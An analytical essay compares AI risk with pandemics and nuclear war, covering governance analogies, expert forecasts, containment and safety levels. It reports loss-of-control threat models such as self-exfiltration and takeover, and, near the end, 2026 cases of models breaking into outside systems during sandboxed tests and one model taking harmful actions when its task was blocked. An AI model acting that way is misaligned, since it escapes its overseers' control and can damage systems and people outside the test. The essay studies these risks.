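# Is AI risk like a pandemic or nuclear war? Containment, proliferation and deterrence compared

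## Where the comparison came from and how to test it

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed it by the day it came out.

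The sentence carried weight because of who signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the companies that build the most capable AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed professors from Chinese universities and researchers who study pandemics and nuclear technology, and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, was another signatory.

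The sentence makes a claim only about priority. Signing it did not commit anyone to the view that AI spreads like a virus, or that treaties could control it as they have controlled nuclear weapons. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further. He called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. He said the public had paid little attention to pandemics until COVID-19, and he argued that the world had cooperated successfully against nuclear war and should now make the same effort on AI. Listing AI among grave dangers does not support these claims about what to do.

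Nuclear-style remedies were already under discussion before the statement appeared. Two weeks earlier, on May 16, a US Senate subcommittee had questioned Altman. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley wonders whether AI will turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked why AI should not be licensed too. Altman agreed, having already suggested licensing and testing for AI models above some threshold of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the witness who disagreed. She wanted rules for risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

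Six days later Altman and two colleagues wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They expected that projects to build it would eventually need "something like an IAEA", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also proposed an equivalent body. Altman raised the idea again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). He had little prospect of American help, because the US administration rejects binding international rules and new governance bodies for AI, as Brookings, a Washington research institute, reported from the same summit.

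The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, inspired a very different proposal, to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The first recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to do so. The commission advises Congress on China, and its twelve members voted unanimously for the report in November 2024. A year later the White House (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme of AI for science, and described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

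People have used nuclear history to argue both for inspecting the strongest AI projects and for making sure their own country builds such systems first. Altman has been close to both positions. Fortune (2025) described his May 2025 Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 request for a licensing agency, but nine months after testifying he again asked for an atomic-style agency. Since the comparison can be used to support both slowing down and speeding up, people must be choosing between them for other reasons.

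### Three dangers in one phrase

"Extinction from AI" could happen in at least three ways, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between them. Misuse means people use AI to cause harm on purpose, for example to attack a power grid. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. War between states means governments fight over AI or with it. For example, one government might strike a rival's AI project, or a military AI system might help turn a crisis into a war.

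Each danger requires stopping someone or something different. The threat of retaliation can deter a government, which has cities to lose, but it has no effect on a virus that has leaked from a laboratory. There is also no good reason to assume it would deter an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

The 2023 hearing shows how easily people confuse these dangers. Graham's template was reactor licensing, which is a check on careless or unqualified operators. But according to SecurityWeek, Altman wanted a new agency to block AI models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and leave the company's computers. A reactor can melt down, but it can't copy itself or leave its site.

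The remedies also apply to different parts of an AI system. A model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, an automated process that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program performs well on a mass of examples. Those numbers, stored in a file, are the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file. Compute is the work that specialised chips do to train or run a model, and engineers measure training compute in operations. Weights are information, so copying them costs almost nothing, and writers who liken AI to a virus are usually thinking of how weights spread. Those who liken it to uranium are usually thinking of compute, which needs electricity and hardware that somebody has to make, ship and house.

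Whether AI could help someone make a pathogen is a separate question from whether AI resembles a pathogen. The first question is about misuse. What spreads in that case is an ordinary biological agent, and vaccines and quarantine work or fail against it as they would against any other. Only the second question is about what AI itself is like. A model might be an excellent virology tutor and have no tendency to spread, so evidence on the first question doesn't settle the second. The nuclear comparison has a similar ambiguity, since the use of AI in a country's nuclear forces is a different problem from AI being a technology like the bomb.

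### A test for borrowed remedies

A remedy carries over from viruses or bombs to AI only if AI shares the feature that made the remedy work. To apply this rule, one has to know what the remedy did and which fact about the virus or the bomb made it work.

Klyman and Piliero describe deals in which the United States helps other countries develop nuclear power. The partner receives fuel for light-water reactors and in return agrees not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors. The United States pursues such deals with nearly 50 countries. They make sense because generating electricity and making bombs diverge at an identifiable step. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from the spent fuel, so a country can give up those processes and still generate nuclear power.

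Klyman and Piliero find no such step in AI. The same system that helps a scientist synthesise a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and it has no separate "mode" for each. The nearest equivalent is the guardrails developers add to restrict harmful use, but these can be removed cheaply by training the model a little further on dangerous data. A government therefore cannot share the useful part and withhold the harmful part, as it can with reactor fuel, so the fuel bargain fails the test.

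The test has to be applied to each remedy separately, because this one's failure does not mean that others fail. Controls on advanced chips, for instance, borrow from a different nuclear remedy and depend on a scarce physical input, which the missing line between civilian and military AI does not affect.

The rule will not settle everything. A remedy might work on AI for a different reason than it worked on nuclear weapons, in which case the nuclear record does not support it and its advocates must argue for it separately. The remedy may also have worked less well on nuclear weapons than its advocates remember. Rinaldi (2026), in *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA* ("What nuclear weapons can teach us about regulating AI"), objects that non-proliferation never freed the world from the prospect of nuclear war. On his account, even a faithful copy would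 leave people living with the danger.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, and expressly not in its physics, because both carry a risk of irreversible catastrophe. That shared risk is a sound reason to worry about AI, but it isn't enough to show that nuclear controls would work for AI. Nuclear controls owed much of their effectiveness to the physics, which made rare materials and complex plants necessary. The same paper acknowledges that copying an AI model costs little once somebody releases the weights.

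### An argument about biorisk

David Manheim, a researcher who works on biological and AI risks, compared the two dangers in a blog post, *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. He covered the range of targets each can attack, the money spent on countermeasures and the standards that laboratories must follow, among other points, and found the differences "much more compelling than the analogies". He set aside how AI and biological risk might interact, as a critical but different topic. People debated at length under the post whether differences count against a comparison as a whole or only against particular uses of it.

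A commenter named Steve objected that David Manheim seemed to be adding up the similarities, subtracting the differences and treating the result as a general score. Steve argued that no such score exists, because whether two things are alike depends on the topic of conversation. He and Manheim, for example, are nearly identical in a conversation about cardiovascular physiology across the animal kingdom, but probably not in one about favourite films. Whether a difference between two things undermines a comparison therefore depends on the point someone is using the comparison to make.

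Manheim's own list supports Steve's point, because some of its items are stronger reasons than others to doubt that pandemic policies would work for AI. Manheim observes that doctors and laboratories know where to report a disease outbreak, while AI has no body to receive incident reports. Even if this is still true, it only describes what governments have built so far. It gives no reason to think that incident reporting would fail for AI, and it might even be a reason to set it up. Manheim also observes that researchers tend to accept safety protocols for pathogens because the protocols protect them from infection. This difference matters more, because a careless AI developer runs no comparable personal risk. Anyone who wants to borrow laboratory rules for AI has to give developers another reason to follow them.

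Manheim granted that ideal reasoners could keep the likenesses and differences apart, but complained that people in practice do not. In his experience, speakers either draw the comparison carefully and discuss the relevant differences, or draw it badly, and the bad versions were spreading. He extended Steve's example by supposing people went around saying that anyone who dislikes Steve will probably dislike David. Then, he argued, it would be fair to say that Steve is generally a poor guide to David. Steve replied that nobody can explain anything without analogies. Even "AI runs on computer chips" makes listeners draw on what they know of other things that run on chips, and some of that will mislead them.

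By the end, Manheim and Steve disagreed less than the post's title suggests. Manheim offered to add "Often" to the title, and Steve called that an improvement. Among the comparisons Manheim could accept was that AI is worrying because its progress is exponential, and COVID-19 taught people that they must act early against things that grow that way. He strongly opposed the bare claims that AI poses uncontrollable risks "like pathogens do" or needs the kind of regulation that pathogens get. The comparison he accepts names a shared feature and draws one conclusion from it, while those he rejects name no feature for a listener to check. Steve is therefore right on the logic, and Manheim's examples follow Steve's rule. Manheim's remaining claim, that most people who hear a loose comparison will not stop to check it, is empirical, and neither man offered more than his own experience as evidence.

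### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that sought lessons for AI in the nuclear age (*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, 2025). She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up reference lists. A work qualified if AI risk or governance was its main subject and it drew explicitly on nuclear technology, history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with an actual nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing law to military AI.

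Those exclusions probably bias the sample. Writers who think the comparison is worthless have little reason to study a nuclear case and draw recommendations from it, so most of the 43 works probably came from people who expected to learn something. The review is good evidence of what such writers can learn from the comparison, but weaker evidence of how useful it is in general.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some look at the early nuclear years, especially from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible and a few tried to prevent it. Others deal with security and strategy, including technological races, control of the chip supply, and deterrence. One deterrence proposal is that states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Still others look for models for international institutions and agreements,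 and the atomic agency is often proposed and often criticized as one.

The newest area is domestic safety regulation. Writers borrow from nuclear power the principle that an operator must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold. From nuclear liability law they borrow the principle that the operator is liable for an accident, often with compulsory insurance. Hatz finds this area quite optimistic, and the test suggests why. Licensing and liability need an identifiable operator whom a regulator can inspect, fine or close. A large AI company fits that description, as an electricity utility does. With an open-weight model, the operator is whoever downloaded the file, so there is less reason for optimism.

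Her central finding is that scholars compare AI to nuclear technology for several purposes that, she argues, do not require the two to be closely similar. This answers the complaint that they are too different for the comparison to be useful.

The nuclear comparison supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that strategists spent decades working out. These can help to describe AI rivalry even where they do not fit, because people can use them to say exactly where the comparison fails. In one of the works Hatz covers, Stafford and colleagues modelled AI competition by combining the dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the dynamics of a patent race. They found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, and that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

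Nuclear history also contains warnings for AI. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. By one account, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and the lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in somebody else's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord took a different warning from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He concluded that even with security as good as that project's, the key ideas about powerful AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety research at the end. He therefore rejects plans that postpone safety work until then.

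The comparison also makes bold options respectable. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to seek international control of atomic energy, and for a few years after 1944 governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have sounded naive. Under one scheme from that period, an international organisation would have held the dangerous technology, and some recent writers have revived this idea for AI.

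Concepts escape the test because they only need to make a situation clearer. Bold options escape it too, as long as they are treated only as options. The Baruch Plan shows that serious people once discussed international ownership of a dangerous technology, and that they failed to agree on it. Warnings depend more on the two cases being alike than Hatz allows. She is right that some warnings come from the differences, as when a scholar discovers that an inspection method built for uranium will not work on software. But a past failure predicts a new one only while its cause is still present. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI if today's weaker party would suspect the same thing for the same reason, which is a question about the present. Two of the scholars in her review also caution that the nuclear age happened only once, and a sample of one makes it hard to tell which of its features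 mattered.

### The charge that it misleads regardless

A second set of critics focuses less on what scholars can learn from nuclear history than on how the comparison affects governments. Rebecca Gibbons, who writes on nuclear policy, is the most direct of them. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) observes that analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, and that the nuclear analogy appears to have become the dominant one. She argues that it is misdirecting American policy. Her evidence includes the commission's 2024 recommendation and a remark by the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, who called the present AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

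Other critics object to how the nuclear comparison portrays danger. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, criticises the 2023 statement for an all-or-nothing idea of catastrophe that dates from the early Cold War. It proposes nuclear winter as a better analogy, though still a nuclear one, because the disruption already under way through disinformation and polarisation spreads in slow and uncertain cascades.

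AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the broader argument that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs so fundamentally from nuclear technology that any policy built around the analogy is conceptually flawed. That claim is too strong to apply to every policy. AI's generality makes schemes that must tell peaceful uses from hostile ones, such as the fuel bargain, unworkable, but it does no obvious harm to a rule that a developer must test a system before releasing it.

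Some researchers choose the comparison knowing all this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear arms control, though it admits that no analogy fits AI exactly. It argues that AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, and that mixing several models would make the argument less clear. This is a reasonable way to convey the stakes, but it is very close to what worries the critics, because people who rely on a familiar intuition also take on assumptions they haven't examined.

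There is little evidence that the comparison has changed policy. American officials do talk about a Manhattan Project for AI, but they had reasons to want a race with China before they used the phrase, and it may only have helped them sell the race. None of these critics shows a decision that would have gone differently under another metaphor. But the history of the Manhattan Project itself counts against the slogan. If Ord has read that history correctly, the programme that the commission wants to imitate could not keep its secrets from its main rival, and a country that repeated it should expect a short lead.

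Critics of the nuclear comparison still draw on nuclear history where they think a particular lesson applies. Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences outweigh the similarities, recommend that the United States and China share safety technology, as the Americans once shared with the Soviets the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons draws a lesson from the American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone. Many Americans are uneasy about this power, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's ability to strike first. She points out that the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model whose misuse might eventually harm millions. The two decisions differ in almost every other way, since a missile kills within the hour and a released model does its damage later, through the people who use it. But the remedy of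 requiring a second person's consent depends only on one person being able to decide alone, which, by Gibbons's description, is also the case at AI companies.

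## How the three dangers differ in scale, speed and evidence

The *Statement on AI Risk* listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that people know much more about. Pandemics have repeatedly killed on a vast scale. The most common estimate for the 1918 influenza is about 50 million deaths, though published figures range from 17 million to 100 million. For COVID-19, the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million deaths above the normal level in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the number governments had reported.

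Nuclear weapons have killed people in war only twice, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Between 110,000 and 210,000 people had died there by the end of that year. Governments have since set off more than 2,000 test explosions, and they have come close to war by mistake. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, which the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be a false alarm.

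The list of AI incidents is growing, but it includes no catastrophe of this kind. In September 2024, Klyman and Piliero wrote that AI differs from nuclear weapons in part because it "has not yet caused mass deaths". That was still true in December 2026.

### What the records allow one to estimate

People can estimate how often large events happen from a long record of events of many sizes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls as size rises and use that pattern to estimate the frequency of larger impacts that nobody has seen. Epidemiologists can do something similar with natural outbreaks, though less reliably, because medicine and travel keep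 changing. The method fails for a pathogen designed to be worse than natural ones, because past outbreaks don't show what a designer might attempt.

Nuclear tests and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki show what a single weapon does, but the chance of nuclear war is much harder to infer from 81 years without one. If the risk had been 3.6% in every year since 1945, the world would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding nuclear war for the whole period, so the record alone cannot rule out a risk nearly that high. The near-misses suggest that the risk was not negligible, but nobody knows how close each one came to war.

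The damage from a large nuclear war is uncertain too. Smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the fighting, an effect called nuclear winter. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (2023) says this prospect shaped American debate in the 1980s but has had comparatively little attention since the Cold War. The same is true of the economic and political collapse that could spread to countries outside the war. Even the effects of a limited exchange are in dispute. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) questions whether any such exchange could be relied on to stay below the threshold for nuclear winter, since every use of the weapons might escalate.

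This kind of arithmetic is almost useless for AI. ChatGPT, which introduced the current kind of AI to a mass public, appeared in late 2022. Even if AI had carried a 50% risk of catastrophe in each of the four years since, the world would still have had a one-in-sixteen chance of avoiding one. The four years are also not repeated trials of the same thing, because the systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022.

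### What forecasters made of the three dangers

Where records are lacking, people rely on judgment. The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgments was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on the various dangers and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

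The participants made forecasts, argued with one another for months and revised their numbers. The organisers paid for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean some 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed about 3% of the people then alive, and COVID-19 far fewer, so even the long pandemic record has little to offer on events of this size. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 9%. These were their median estimates for extinction:

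| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

The institute reported that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap is about eightfold for AI, much the same as for nuclear war, and a hundredfold for engineered pathogens. The gap in points was widest for AI partly because both groups considered it the most likely cause of extinction.

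Still, the AI experts were divided among themselves. A quarter gave a figure of 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read participants' written reasons and found hardly any quantitative models behind them. One reason was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity while cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. People who disagree about the risk of nuclear war can at least argue over the same past crises, whereas those who disagreed about AI had only scenarios like these.

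Four months of argument changed neither side's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence and updating on it, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will arrive in time to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

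There are also more ordinary explanations. Participants who commented under the institute's announcement recalled hasty notes, anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. One had forgotten the question by the time the reply came. Another wondered whether team loyalties had made people stubborn. The two groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

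The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Even a clear difference would have been little help in deciding which group to trust on very unlikely events, as a thought experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor shows. In it, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so rates a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. Telling the two apart by their scores with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

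The wording of the question may affect estimates even more than the choice of forecaster. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, but this was not tested in the tournament. All the forecasts predate ChatGPT, so while they are good evidence that informed people disagreed in 2022, they don't reliably indicate the risk now.

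### Sudden catastrophe and accumulating harm

Forecasts of extinction by a given date give little information about how it would happen. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, usually because a superintelligent system takes over. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken a society's ability to recover, until a further shock that it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

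Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a story set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these, but Kasirzadeh argues that they feed one another, as when a government responds to unrest with more surveillance, which provokes more unrest. The story helps readers imagine such a collapse but does not show that it is likely. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to tell harm that is building towards collapse from harm that a society is absorbing.

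The CISAC essay that likens AI to nuclear winter has a similar aim. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) credits it to Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack. The essay warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. But nuclear winter is an awkward model for the disinformation and polarisation that worry Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack, because it begins with a war that might last an afternoon and only the aftermath is slow. Climate change, which Kasirzadeh also mentions, is a closer match because no single emission starts it.

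Kasirzadeh counts the build-up of nuclear weapons as accumulative too, because each addition raises tension a little. Toby Ord, in a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, treats nuclear weapons as the standard case of sudden catastrophe and climate change as the gradual one. Both can be right, because arsenals and tensions grow over decades, but the destruction could then take hours. A risk that builds slowly can therefore still cause sudden harm.

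A pandemic can start with one infection, grow for weeks before anyone notices it and then kill for years. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases to the World Health Organization on December 31, 2019, and the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020. Governments could use those ten weeks to test, trace and close borders, whereas a missile attack would leave them only minutes to respond.

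The choice of remedy should depend mainly on how much time passes between the first sign of trouble and irreversible harm. For AI, that time varies with the kind of harm. A takeover by a superintelligent system might leave no time, a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks might leave weeks, and the erosion of public trust leaves years, though people may find it hard to agree that it is happening.

### Is AI an ordinary technology?

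The best-known case that AI's effects will come slowly is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, a general-purpose technology that changes society over decades while people remain in control of it.

Their argument starts from the gap between what a technology can do and what people do with it. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, customers have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

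The essay predicts that progress will be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Epic, a software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point the doctor no longer needed a warning. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which limits how much harm a bad system can do.

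Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that nobody would give such a system power over anything important before it had proved reliable on smaller jobs. For example, if a robot robbed a shop because its owner wanted paperclips quickly, the owner would not give it another task.

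They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more study will not show that it was impossible. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. A speculative risk can still deserve urgent attention, and astronomers kept measuring YR4 because they could not yet rule out a collision.

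The essay leaves out military AI, so it offers no reassurance about war between states. It argues that accidents with civilian AI should be compared to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. A reactor accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it, so each government has its own reason to regulate, and no arms race in unsafe reactors ever developed. The essay still predicts inequality, concentrated power and a weaker press, much like Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms, but says these are unlikely to end in extinction.

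*AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Another reply is that a missing precedent is not evidence of safety. In July 1945, after the first bomb test, nuclear weapons had killed nobody in war, but a forecaster who relied on that record would have been proved wrong within weeks by the bombing of Hiroshima.

However, physicists in 1945 could use theory to predict roughly what the bomb would do, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a very capable AI system would behave. The lack of precedent therefore justifies neither confidence in safety nor any particular probability of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that concrete evidence of such risks may come too late to act on.

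AI's abilities had advanced very quickly by late 2026. An old thought experiment, which Kasirzadeh retells, imagines an AI system that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 the hypothesis was proved with the help of AI, and no such takeover occurred. This is at best weak evidence against the scenario, since a system can be brilliant at mathematics without having the means or the inclination to seize resources. The rapid progress does not refute the "normal technology" view either, because Narayanan and Kapoor said in a 2025 guide to their essay that they expected slow effects even if abilities kept advancing rapidly.

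The economy has so far behaved roughly as they predicted. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted this part of their case at a time when American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He disagreed with them about safety, because AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their makers do not foresee.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore gives no protection against misuse. For that, the paper relies on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do, as happened with earlier software for finding security flaws. It acknowledges that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites for a period in the early internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended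 now.

In the autumn of 2026, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks within about three months. The centre also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor put great weight on organisations extending trust to AI step by step because they say its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. That premise has held up less well. In 2026, models from several companies broke into real outside systems during tests, before the stage when customers decide how far to trust them.

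## Whether AI can be contained like a laboratory pathogen

The companies ran those tests in sandboxes, computer environments meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. A sandbox is the closest thing AI developers have to a high-security laboratory. Such laboratories handle microbes every day that could kill large numbers of people, yet they seldom harm the public, so many people hope similar methods could contain a dangerous AI model.

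### Matching the barrier to the hazard

American laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels, and many other countries use a similar scale. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below it and adds more.

Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make a healthy adult ill. Staff wash their hands, keep food out of the room and can work on an open bench. Level 2 is for germs such as *Salmonella* that cause disease, but seldom a deadly one. The laboratory restricts entry and trains staff on the particular germ. Staff use a safety cabinet, which draws air away from them, for anything that could throw droplets into the air.

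Biosafety level 3 is for germs that can kill people who inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Staff enter through two sets of doors and handle the germs only in cabinets. Fans pull air inward so that it can't drift into the corridor. Level 4 is for Ebola and similar viruses, many of which have no vaccine or treatment. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or reach into a closed cabinet through built-in gloves, and they shower before leaving. The laboratory occupies its own building or an isolated part of one, filters its air and sterilises its waste.

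Biosafety levels match a laboratory's barriers to the hazard of its work, which depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. Testing a patient's blood for a virus is less risky than growing the same virus by the litre, and may need a lower level. Laboratories follow the levels because those without the right barriers don't get the work. In the United States, funders require the levels, and federal inspectors register and visit laboratories that hold the most dangerous microbes.

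### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave an attacker little that a search engine would not. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could do some work on their own. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later, and promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

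Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to the company's announcement, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Claude 4 You*, one set of measures made the model's weights harder to steal, and another limited the model's use for developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Both sets of measures guard against people. Biologists use "biosafety" to mean protecting people from a germ and "biosecurity" to mean protecting the germ from thieves. Despite its name, Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 mainly resembled biosecurity. The break-ins of 2026 corresponded to failures of biosafety, because the danger came from what the models themselves did.

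Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and withdrew its promise to stop unilaterally. The policy now relies more on disclosure, including risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The revision removed the feature that makes biosafety levels binding. A laboratory without a level 4 suite may not grow Ebola, however far ahead its rivals are, whereas Anthropic writes its own levels and decides what to do when it falls short of them. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had temporarily halted some training and some cybersecurity tests.

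### Measuring a hazard after creating it

A laboratory usually knows which pathogen a tube contains before anyone opens it, and doctors have studied some diseases, such as tuberculosis, for well over a century. An AI developer learns what a model can do by testing it after training, and may miss any ability that nobody thought to test. Anthropic therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them, much as a careful laboratory treats an unfamiliar germ as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

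Biologists can also create pathogens with properties they did not foresee. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice added a gene to the mousepox virus, which they understood well, and the new strain killed even many vaccinated mice. Training a new AI model is closer to that experiment than to routine work with a familiar germ. The relevant precedent is the review that some governments and funders now require before experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

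A developer can underestimate a hazard even after testing, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of its cases. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic trained two versions, one of them with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on safety tests, though within normal variation, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake.

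Anthropic later built a simulated task that had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while none of the seven other models exceeded 39%. Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, but they do show that its checks before release had missed a large difference between Mythos 5 and its other models.

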